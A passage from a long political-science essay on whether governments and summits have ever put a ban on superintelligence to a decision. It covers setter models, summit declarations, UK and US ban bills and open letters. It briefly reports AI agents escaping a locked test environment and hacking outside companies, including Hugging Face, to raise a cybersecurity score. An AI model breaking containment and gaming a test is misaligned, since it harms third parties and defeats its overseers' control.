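A default of 0 would not give the median voter what she wants either. Facing a take-it-or-leave-it offer, she ends up with 60, which she likes no better than 0. With a default of 20 the proposer could get only 40, and with a default of 30 he could get nothing beyond 30. So when the default is below her ideal, making it stricter gives the proposer more leverage, as a worse bridge did for the highway department. Romer and Rosenthal made the same argument against "zero-base" budgeting, a proposal to review federal programmes from scratch every few years. They thought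 it might strengthen agencies whose work Congress was unwilling to see stop. Likewise, if opponents of superintelligence win a ban that most voters think is too strict, the industry's allies might write the only alternative on offer. But in this example, the median voter does at least as well with a default of 0 as with one of 90, whoever controls the agenda.

### How much the models leave out

In *The Setter Model* (1990), Rosenthal himself wrote that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". To predict an outcome, he explained, a researcher has to specify what the setter and the voters want, what the rules are, what each side knows, and whether voters look ahead.

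In the worked example, everyone knows what everyone else wants. If the proposer facing a default of 0 instead overestimated the median voter's tolerance and offered 65, she would reject the offer and he would end up with 0. Mistakes matter less when the default is 90. The median voter would prefer 80 to the default even if her ideal were 84, and the gatekeeper would keep the question closed as long as he expected her ideal to be below 70. So the result that favours building does not depend on measuring opinion precisely.

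Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, considered uncertain turnout and a setter who can use a series of elections. Lupia (1992) studied voters who are unsure what the setter wants and who know the status quo better than the new proposal. That last assumption suits a school budget but seems doubtful for superintelligence, where the default is that companies keep building. Voters can't look up where that leads the way they can look up last year's spending. They may refuse a limit they would otherwise have accepted if they underestimate the danger of the default, or accept a poor offer if they exaggerate it.

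The single scale matters more. It combines whether to build superintelligence, how fast and under what rules, and only 0 is a clear refusal to build. Real policies also differ in who pays and who benefits. Shepsle and Weingast note that once policies vary in several ways, some majority can almost always defeat any given policy, so free amendment no longer leads reliably to the median voter's ideal. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) study an agenda setter who can make one proposal after another, fitting each to whatever the previous votes have left in place. They find that if policies can vary in enough ways, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the original default, even though the voters look ahead and she cannot commit to future proposals.

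That result limits what prior approval can achieve. A proposer who wanted 80 could perhaps start from 0, win one majority with a share of the tax revenue from data centres, and then assemble a different majority for the next step. But he would have to remain the only person making proposals. In a legislature where several committees, parties and a president compete to set the agenda, the default probably keeps much of its importance.

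The models also have a single deciding body, whereas companies build AI under several governments. If one legislature chose 30 and another left its policy at 90, developers could continue in the second country. Some legislators may vote differently because they expect this. A gatekeeper in one country can block a national limit, but allowing a vote there would not by itself bring the worldwide outcome to 30.

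The model also fits private companies poorly. They don't have to propose anything to a legislature while the default suits them, so the gatekeepers and proposers in the example are public officials, whose aims may not match the industry's. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the law sets the default and the setter cannot change it, but AI companies can change what is left to decide by continuing to develop AI. If one of them built a superintelligence before the vote, the legislature could no longer choose 0 in the sense of never having built one.

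Researchers have found gatekeeping hard to test even for ordinary bills. In *A Direct Test of Legislative Gatekeeping*, Thieme attributes this to a lack of estimates of the status quo, without which researchers risk studying only the questions that gatekeepers let through. Thieme addressed this with data on the positions of private interests. AI researchers could try something similar with companies' recorded positions on bills, including bills that never reached a vote, though companies may not reveal what they really want.

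### What a voter can be sure of

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) offers another mathematical model of agenda control, with one person and an AI adviser but no legislature. The person follows the advice some fraction of the time, and the adviser can raise that fraction by encouraging reliance. Oberman measures the person's power by the best result they can guarantee for any given goal, even if the adviser's messages are as unhelpful as possible. If the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone, greater reliance never raises any of these guarantees and typically lowers them.

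In his simplest case, the person earns one point each time they do a difficult task that they value. If they follow advice 40 per cent of the time, they can guarantee themselves only 0.6 points a round. If a kind adviser always recommends the difficult task, the person earns the full point, but can still guarantee only 0.6 because the adviser could stop being kind.

Oberman interprets Bachrach and Baratz's agenda control as this reduction in what a person can guarantee before anyone contests a particular choice. Extending the idea to the worked example helps separate a voter's power from her luck. Under free amendment, the median voter can guarantee 30. If she faces a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the default is 90, she can guarantee only 90, even if the proposer happens to share her views and offers 30. What she can guarantee seems a better measure of agenda control than the outcome alone,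 because it does not depend on the proposer's goodwill.

Oberman leaves the shaping of wants, Lukes's addition to the theory, for future work. The setter and gatekeeper models also take people's ideals as given. If someone had raised the median voter's ideal from 10 to 30 by persuading her that a ban was impossible, the worked example would still use 30 as what she wants.

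## Which questions governments and summits have put on the table

The second of the four tests for a nondecision is whether the bodies with authority over a question do not address it. For superintelligence, much of the evidence is public because governments publish the agendas and final texts of their meetings. Anyone can use these to sort the meetings by the question each addressed: whether to build superintelligence, how fast, under what rules, or for whose benefit.

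Under the second test, a text deals with whether to build advanced AI only if it treats not building it as a possible answer. Testing, audits and incident reports come under the heading of rules. Pauses and staged development come under speed, while jobs, access and market concentration come under benefit. Some texts belong under several headings.

Such a reading can show that a question is absent from the record, but not why. The final text would look the same whether governments had discussed a ban in private and dropped it or nobody had proposed one. Absence from an international declaration is also weaker evidence than absence from a legislature's business, because dozens of governments have to accept a declaration and any of them can press to remove a sentence.

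### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Lord Colgrain told the House of Lords in January 2026 that it brought together companies, academics and representatives of 28 countries (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and agreed to study the risks together and develop policies to manage them. The risk of catastrophe is the main reason people give for not building superintelligence. The governments accepted that this risk might be real, and responded with a programme of research and testing.

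The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to addressing whether to build advanced AI. Sixteen companies promised to set a limit beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below it. A company that kept this promise might have to abandon a superintelligence. But each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has reached it, so the decision stays with the companies. Ministers in Seoul also said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks in time for the next summit, but the statement from that summit contained none.

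The French government called the Paris summit of February 2025 the AI Action Summit. Its final statement is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The United States and Britain declined to sign it, and Vice President JD Vance said at the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A year later India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The organisers built the programme around "people, planet and progress", with working groups on subjects such as skills and access to computing power. One group dealt with safe and trusted AI.

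In 27 months, the summits' emphasis moved from rules to benefits. Most of the governments at the New Delhi summit have no company close to building superintelligence, but they can influence whether their citizens share in the gains from AI, so the shift need not mean that anyone suppressed the subject of danger. Still, none of the four summits invited governments to consider whether anyone should build superintelligence.

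### Experts and diplomats

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A peer quoted by Westminster Brief (2026) described the second edition, from February 2026, as a scientific assessment guided by 100 experts from 30 countries. The experts summarise evidence and do not recommend policies. They can write that people might lose control of advanced AI and describe how far researchers disagree about it, but they can't advise governments to ban superintelligence or to build it. This restriction probably makes the findings easier for governments with different policies to accept.

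Someone else has to turn the report's findings into a demand. The same peer cited its finding that AI capabilities were improving faster than expected, and asked for a commission to investigate progress towards superintelligent AI. The minister replied that the government's AI Security Institute had already carried out more than 30 tests of frontier models.

The United Nations adopted a similar division of labour. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 members and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet once a year. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. A government could use the dialogue to call for a ban on superintelligence, but the dialogue has no power to impose one.

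The Security Council can bind states. On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the council that AI could bring either a renaissance of creativity and discovery or an industrial revolution of "upheaval and disarray". Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports this and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in a separate briefing that AI could endanger humanity as a whole "if managed poorly". Both men warned the diplomats of a danger, but Amodei's condition ties it to bad management, so the obvious remedy is better management.

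The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". The United States has a veto in the Security Council, so a binding resolution against superintelligence could not pass while he held this position. Trump stated his refusal openly, and an American veto would have defeated the resolution's sponsors in a public dispute, which is an exercise of power in its first dimension.

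### Rules for systems that companies will build

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of these texts, because it is law. Since August 2025 it has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. If a company uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train one, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The company must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can also require a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

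European legislators used the Act to ban some practices, such as social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour and treats them badly because of the rating. Superintelligence is not among the prohibited practices. The Commission's power to withdraw a model also comes too late for anyone who wants a decision before training, because a company can train a model and use it internally before selling it.

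The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is slightly better on that point. The companies promised to monitor their models during training as well as after release, and to ensure that the models do not break into other systems. When a check fails, the accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), requires both the internal team and the board committee to ensure that "any issues are remediated". Remedying an issue means repairing the system or its safeguards, so even a failed check does not oblige a board to consider abandoning the system.

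The accord also gives no outsider the power to stop a company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, and that the companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. The signatories add that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu reads this as preserving the possibility of a tougher federal regime. It does, but "these steps" are the controls and audits, so a law that codified them would still be about rules, not about whether to build advanced AI.

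The accord also doesn't address how fast AI is developed, though it was signed by Amodei, whom Basu calls the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both descriptions fit the text, which may be why six rival companies were able to sign it in one afternoon.

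The United States and China lead the world in AI investment, and their governments are probably the two best placed to make a ban on superintelligence effective. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at the White House on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected that at their next meeting, in Shenzhen, the two sides would exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports his remarks, calls the subject of the dialogue "superintelligence", using the term in the Trump administration's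 broad sense.

An alert system is useful only if both countries keep building AI that might cause serious incidents. It could still be a first step towards firmer limits, since governments that never exchange warnings are unlikely to agree on a prohibition. But it was a small step in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that one week after Bessent spoke, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

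| Forum or text | Whether to build | How fast | Under what rules | For whose benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | No | No | Yes: shared study of risks, testing | Briefly |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Partly: companies promise to stop at limits they set | No | Yes: company safety commitments | Briefly |
| Paris summit, 2025 | No | No | Briefly | Yes: access, jobs, energy, competition |
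| New Delhi summit, 2026 | No | No | Yes: one working group | Yes: skills, access to computing |
| International AI Safety Report | No: evidence only | Evidence on the pace of progress | Evidence on safeguards | Evidence on effects |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Not in the mandate, though a government could raise it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Security Council briefing, September 2026 | Not in the remarks reported | Not in the remarks reported | Yes: dangers of bad management | Briefly |
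| EU rules for general-purpose models | No | No | Yes: binding duties | Partly: copyright |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | No | Yes: voluntary controls and audits | In the preamble |
| US–China dialogue, from September 2026 | No | No | Yes: testing, alerts | No |

The second column is as empty as we would expect if the charge of nondecision were right. The third, on speed, is almost as empty, which complicates the charge. Many people who want superintelligence would accept a slower pace, so governments' reluctance to discuss speed suggests that they are avoiding anything that would hold their companies back, rather than the question of prohibition in particular.

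### Fifteen hours in the Senate

Final texts reveal little about the discussion that led to them, but transcripts of hearings reveal more. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined transcripts of six hearings that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024 under the title "Oversight of AI". Twenty-one witnesses gave 15 hours of recorded testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, grouped passages of up to six lines into themes, and wrote memos on the beliefs about AI that the speakers shared. Her approach draws on Lukes's third dimension of power and on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that general beliefs about technology affect how people govern each new technology.

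Leach found three such beliefs, which industry witnesses voiced and senators took up. One was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the senators that his company was working on tools that might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not do this. Leach observes that senators tended to drop such qualifications when they repeated these hopes. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

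Speakers also treated AI as inevitable. An executive from the chipmaker Nvidia said that the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal, who compared the industry to a gold rush without rules, said of experts' calls for a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." His remark was a prediction, but he chaired a subcommittee that could have pressed for a pause, so it was also partly a statement about what he would do.

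The third belief, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies build AI that carries American values and that regulating them lightly is part of the American way. Rijul Gupta, who heads a company that detects faked media, warned the senators against China's "state-driven approach". Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. If Congress regulated only uses, it would never face the question of whether a company should build a more powerful system.

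The study supports less than Leach claims in two respects. She writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, putting the figure at ten out of sixteen. Her list has 21 names, eight of them listed purely as industry. Three more combine industry with academic or ethics research, and two used to work in industry. Industry was therefore the largest group, but advocates of a pause were not excluded. The other participants included Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had both signed an open letter in favour of one.

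Leach also concludes that Blumenthal would not consider slowing AI development or limiting the power of the companies behind it. But in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence from an independent body before developing sophisticated general-purpose models. The body could have refused licences, so the default would have changed from allowing development to forbidding it without approval.

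Leach's study shows that the senator in charge mentioned the possibility of a pause and dismissed it as unrealistic, without a discussion of whether it would be desirable. The study can't show that the beliefs it describes went wholly unchallenged, because Leach quotes representative passages and doesn't count how often speakers voiced or disputed each belief.

### Legislators who asked

Several people in Westminster have put the question directly. In October 2025 a parliamentarian asked the British government what powers it was considering over superintelligent AI that threatened national security. The government replied in writing that the possibility of such AI "must be taken seriously" and that existing rules already covered AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In December MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where members cannot call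 a vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The Lords debate of 8 January 2026 came closer to the question of whether to build advanced AI. Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development on British soil and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. Lord Goldsmith supported a prohibition until people know how to control such systems. Other speakers discussed only how to regulate AI. Baroness Cass, arguing for legislation, quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had said that it would be a failure if only the companies made the decisions "about how to build this". That phrase presupposes that somebody will build it.

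Baroness Harding proposed that something like the Warnock committee should answer the question for AI. In 1982 the British government asked that committee, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to consider the social, ethical and legal implications of new techniques in human fertilisation and embryology. One result was a rule that researchers may not keep a human embryo for more than 14 days. According to Harding, nobody at the time could keep one alive for more than a couple of days, so the committee had prohibited something before anyone could do it. The rule has lasted 40 years. Harding complained that the AI Security Institute studies what models do and not what they should do.

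Lord Leong, replying for the government, described its testing programme, its investments and its preference for regulating most AI "at the point of use". He said safety was not about stopping progress. He did not say whether Britain would prevent the development of superintelligence or seek a treaty against it, but he promised to write to peers whose questions he hadn't reached, so the debate may not contain his whole answer. When Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether regulating AI where people use it gave its developers "a free pass", Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. On 26 January a peer repeated the proposal for a commission like Warnock's. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the minister replied that the institute looked at the science and the implications of AI, and that this approach was "bearing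 great fruit".

On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) places it alongside a similar effort in the United States. The draft, published as ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* adds that the bill covers AI able to subvert or displace human authorities to a degree that seriously damages national security. The bill would also create criminal offences, restrict work that could lead to such systems, and oblige the government to seek a global ban.

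This time the government did answer: Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, before Sobel had presented the bill, that the government would not back it because a ban was not the "right approach", though ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security. This counts against the charge as far as the British executive goes, because ministers publicly rejected a specific proposal not to build superintelligence. Parliament itself had still only heard speeches. Sobel's is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual legislator rather than the government, and such bills very rarely become law.

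ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, appears to be behind much of this activity. It drew up Sobel's bill, helped Fairfax with his speech and briefed other peers, and it is trying to get similar bans introduced in other countries. Since the group got its question before both Houses within a year, it has not met much resistance to raising the question, and any resistance must come after the speeches and before a vote.

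A narrower demand has a better chance of a decision because it is an amendment to a government bill, which Parliament has to deal with. Sobel proposed a "kill switch" amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and wrote in PoliticsHome that the Lords should take it forward. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Clement-Jones proposed such an amendment in the Lords. But a power to shut down dangerous systems would govern AI that already exists, and Sobel wrote that it did not address the deeper problem of superintelligence.

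In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligent AI on 3 September and introduced the bill with Representative Greg Casar on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes him asking the Associated Press, "Do we really want to develop a super intelligence" that could act independently of human control once it was smarter than people, and reports that he didn't think so. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill in a personal capacity or in their own names, so it is hard to dismiss as the work of people who don't understand the technology.

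The bill would ban superintelligence permanently but pause other advanced AI only until a new federal department had written rules. After that, companies would need approval to deploy their systems. Sanders and Casar also propose, in their summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, up to 20 years in prison for offenders, the dissolution of companies that break the law (a "corporate death penalty"), and a foreign policy aimed at preventing superintelligence everywhere.

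The bill defines superintelligence broadly, as systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It would therefore ban AI that only matches human ability, which is not superintelligence by the usual definition. A legislator who opposed superintelligence but wanted AI of roughly human ability could reasonably vote against the bill, so its defeat would not quite show that Congress had chosen to allow superintelligence.

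To defeat the bill, Congress would still have to debate it and vote on it, and its introduction obliges neither chamber to do so. The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress with Republican majorities. Other proposals are competing for the same time. Earlier in September, ten House members from both parties had urged their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The question has formally reached Congress, but the bill's introduction does not show that Congress has taken it up.

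### Where a council can refuse

Companies usually need permission to build a data centre, but in the United States they need no such permission to train a more capable model. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, considered Project Blue, a large data-centre development that required the city to annex the land. Residents objected to the water and electricity it would use, and the council voted unanimously against it. The public could speak, and the project could not go ahead in that form without the council's approval.

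The refusal has little bearing on superintelligence. A council decides about land, water, noise and power supply, and most data centres serve many purposes, from storing photographs to running hospital software. Members could vote against Project Blue without holding any opinion on advanced AI. The vote also didn't end the project, because the developer went on to pursue the same site under the county's jurisdiction, with a cooling system that would use less water.

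If enough places refused data centres, companies would run short of computing power, which could slow the development of superintelligence even if no legislature had decided to slow it. A national government might also be able to use data centres to enforce a decision of its own. In the Lords debate, Goldsmith pointed out that the most advanced systems depend on scarce chips, which companies install in data centres, including some in Britain. He asked who should have access to the chips and whether data centres should need emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do.

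## How a demand not to build can fail before it is decided

Since 2022, people who want to slow or stop AI have run into obstacles at several of the stages that *Power and Poverty* lists, from before anyone voices a demand to after a government has granted it. But most of the well-documented obstacles affected demands for slower or safer development rather than the demand that nobody build superintelligence.

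### The demand that safety researchers did not make

In 2022 many people who feared that AI would destroy humanity did not ask anyone to slow it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) reported that people around her had "dismissed and ignored" the idea. She caricatured them as spending a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good super-AI while thinking it delusional to try to get people to stop building a dangerous one.

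Grace's acquaintances gave several reasons for not campaigning. Some expected a campaign to fail, because China or a less careful company would carry on, or because nobody could coordinate the whole world. Others feared alienating their friends in the AI companies, who they hoped would take safety seriously. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who thought a push for regulation would fail and would lead AI researchers to see people like him as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

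People who don't campaign for slower AI progress because they fear punishment are responding to an anticipated reaction. Some put this fear in moral terms and said that campaigning would be "defecting" against the people who build AI. Grace thought they should say "we might get punished" instead, because "defection" suggests that the campaigner is doing something wrong. She noted that in this supposed cooperation, the safety researchers were afraid to represent their own interests while the companies went ahead and built AI.

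Bachrach and Baratz wrote in 1963 that A has power over B only if the two disagree, B complies, and B does so because he fears losing something he values more than what he gives up. In their example, a sentry orders a man in uniform to halt or be shot. The sentry has power over the man if he halts for fear of the gun, but not if he halts because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries. A safety researcher who kept quiet to keep her friends at an AI company resembles the man who fears the gun, but one who kept quiet because she thought a slowdown impossible was not complying with anyone's demand. Bachrach and Baratz also required that whoever makes the threat communicate clearly what he expects, and Grace mentions no company that did so.

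Some of the people Grace describes had no unspoken demand to slow AI. They hoped advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives, thought fast progress might be safer, or enjoyed working out how to create minds. Grace had no strong view on whether to slow AI, but she objected to people rejecting the idea before thinking about it. She warned that she had only a "one-person window" into a large community.

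Grace doubted that the punishment would come. In a survey, the median machine-learning researcher had put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, so she expected many AI researchers to welcome caution. Later events partly support her view. Campaigners published an open letter calling for a pause in 2023, and by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a letter about how to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed that letter. This doesn't prove that a campaign in 2022 would have been well received, because AI was much weaker then. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could not have used the extra time well. He compared studying the dangers of the models available then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

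AI companies benefited from the silence in 2022, but Grace offers no evidence that they tried to cause it. The people who kept quiet chose to do so themselves.

### Sixty-five thousand signatures

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from advanced technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions were met. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* lists these as broad scientific agreement that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in".

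The signatories demand that superintelligence not be built for now. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the group wanted a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one campaigners requested in 2023. Still, someone who expected scientists to agree soon could sign and look forward to superintelligence. The text does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or how the public would give its approval. But by requiring public buy-in, the signatories were in effect demanding that the public get to decide.

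Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatories, including eight Nobel laureates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It also listed seven former members of Congress from both parties.

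Former members cannot introduce a bill, and the signatories did not address their demand to any particular government. No government appears to have answered it formally, and none had to. The companies that went on building benefited, but they would have benefited equally if everyone in authority had read the Statement and nobody had tried to block the demand. So a public demand was made and no decision followed, but no obstacle can be identified.

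Eleven months later, Sanders and Casar brought the demand for a ban to Congress as a bill. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the present one ends in early January 2027. If Congress has not voted on the ban by then, Sanders and Casar will have to start again, even if nobody opposes their bill. The same rule ends thousands of other bills, on all subjects.

### Asking for the means to slow down

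On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training its models, and later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

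Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. In September Dario Amodei, who had signed, went further and wrote that companies must slow down now.

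| | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Essay by Amodei, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its supporters want | A prohibition | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | A slower pace |
| What it would apply to | Superintelligence | Automated AI development | Improvements in the capabilities of AI models |
| When it would start | At once, until both conditions are met | Work on the tools at once, a slowdown only if needed | At once |
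| Who would have to act | Nobody named | The United States government, with others | AI companies, then democratic governments, then other governments |
| Whether development continues | Not of superintelligence | Not stated | Yes, more slowly |

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused the letter's signatories of playing down the danger. He thought the phrase "To realize AI's potential" assumed that AI was a good thing that needed a little extra care. He compared AI to a bridge whose engineers disagreed about whether the risk of disaster was 2 to 20 per cent or more than 90 per cent, and said such a bridge would have to close immediately. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the criticism in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* but defended the vagueness as deliberate. The drafters had asked only for preparation, and had used the word "pacing" where earlier campaigners spoke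 of a pause or a shutdown. This let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether the time to act had come.

The signatories' comments, which Mowshowitz collected, support his reading. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who posts as viemccoy did not favour stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Only a minority of staff signed even this mild request. By one count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff signed on the first day. A demand for a prohibition would presumably have attracted fewer signatures.

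The letter therefore looks like a compromise. It would be suppression if somebody had kept Carroll from asking for more, but he was able to mention a ban in public. The drafters may have left out a ban because they expected their colleagues or employers to object, which would be another case of anticipated reactions. None of them is on record saying so.

The companies' support for the letter is also hard to interpret. Bachrach and Baratz observed that a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept can hardly claim power over Congress when they all pass. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic may have endorsed the letter because it asked for something they already wanted. Competitors who agree to slow down could break antitrust law, as another OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, mentioned. A scheme with government backing would let the companies slow down together, which none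 of them wants to do alone.

Amodei wanted to slow down immediately for two reasons. AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

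But he said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He was prepared to question only recursive self-improvement altogether, which he thought companies should pursue "very carefully, if at all". He also wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, which is a narrower right than a say in whether anyone builds it.

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. When others asked early in his career whether AI was worth the risk, he thought they were treating the risk as fixed, like the odds on a roll of dice. He concluded that how to build AI mattered as well as whether to, since careful developers could lower the risk.

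People who think it undesirable to stop have considered whether to build AI and decided in favour, whereas those who think it merely infeasible may never have considered whether they would want to stop, much like some of Grace's acquaintances in 2022. Amodei holds both views and argues for them openly, so a different belief best explains his essays. That belief also suits his company. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he published the September essay. This is a reason to examine his arguments closely, but it doesn't show that he is insincere. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves that judgement with Anthropic.

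A milder demand can displace a stronger one even if nobody intends it to. Politicians who are worried about AI can adopt the easiest part of a proposal and tell voters that they have acted. The White House accord included independent checks similar to the ones Amodei wanted, but did not require companies to slow down. In November he proposed that Congress legislate speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Congress did this, it might close the route by which many researchers expect companies to reach superintelligence, and it could do so without discussing whether anyone should build it.

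### Attempts to stop state laws

Opponents of superintelligence who failed in Congress could turn to the states. California would be the obvious choice, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. Since 2025, however, the Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI, mainly through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

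| Date | Attempt | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, attached to a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut some federal funds to states with "onerous" ones | Issued, but no court had yet ruled for the task force |
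| March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress had not enacted it |
| June 2026 | House draft with three years of preemption | Replaced by a narrower bill in July |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat some state AI laws as preempted | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on AI developers in three areas | One sponsor was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive |

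Most of this history comes from two Broadband Breakfast articles, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, as the representatives behind the June draft. They also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan is rewriting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without Obernolte in the new Congress, where Democrats will have majorities in both chambers.

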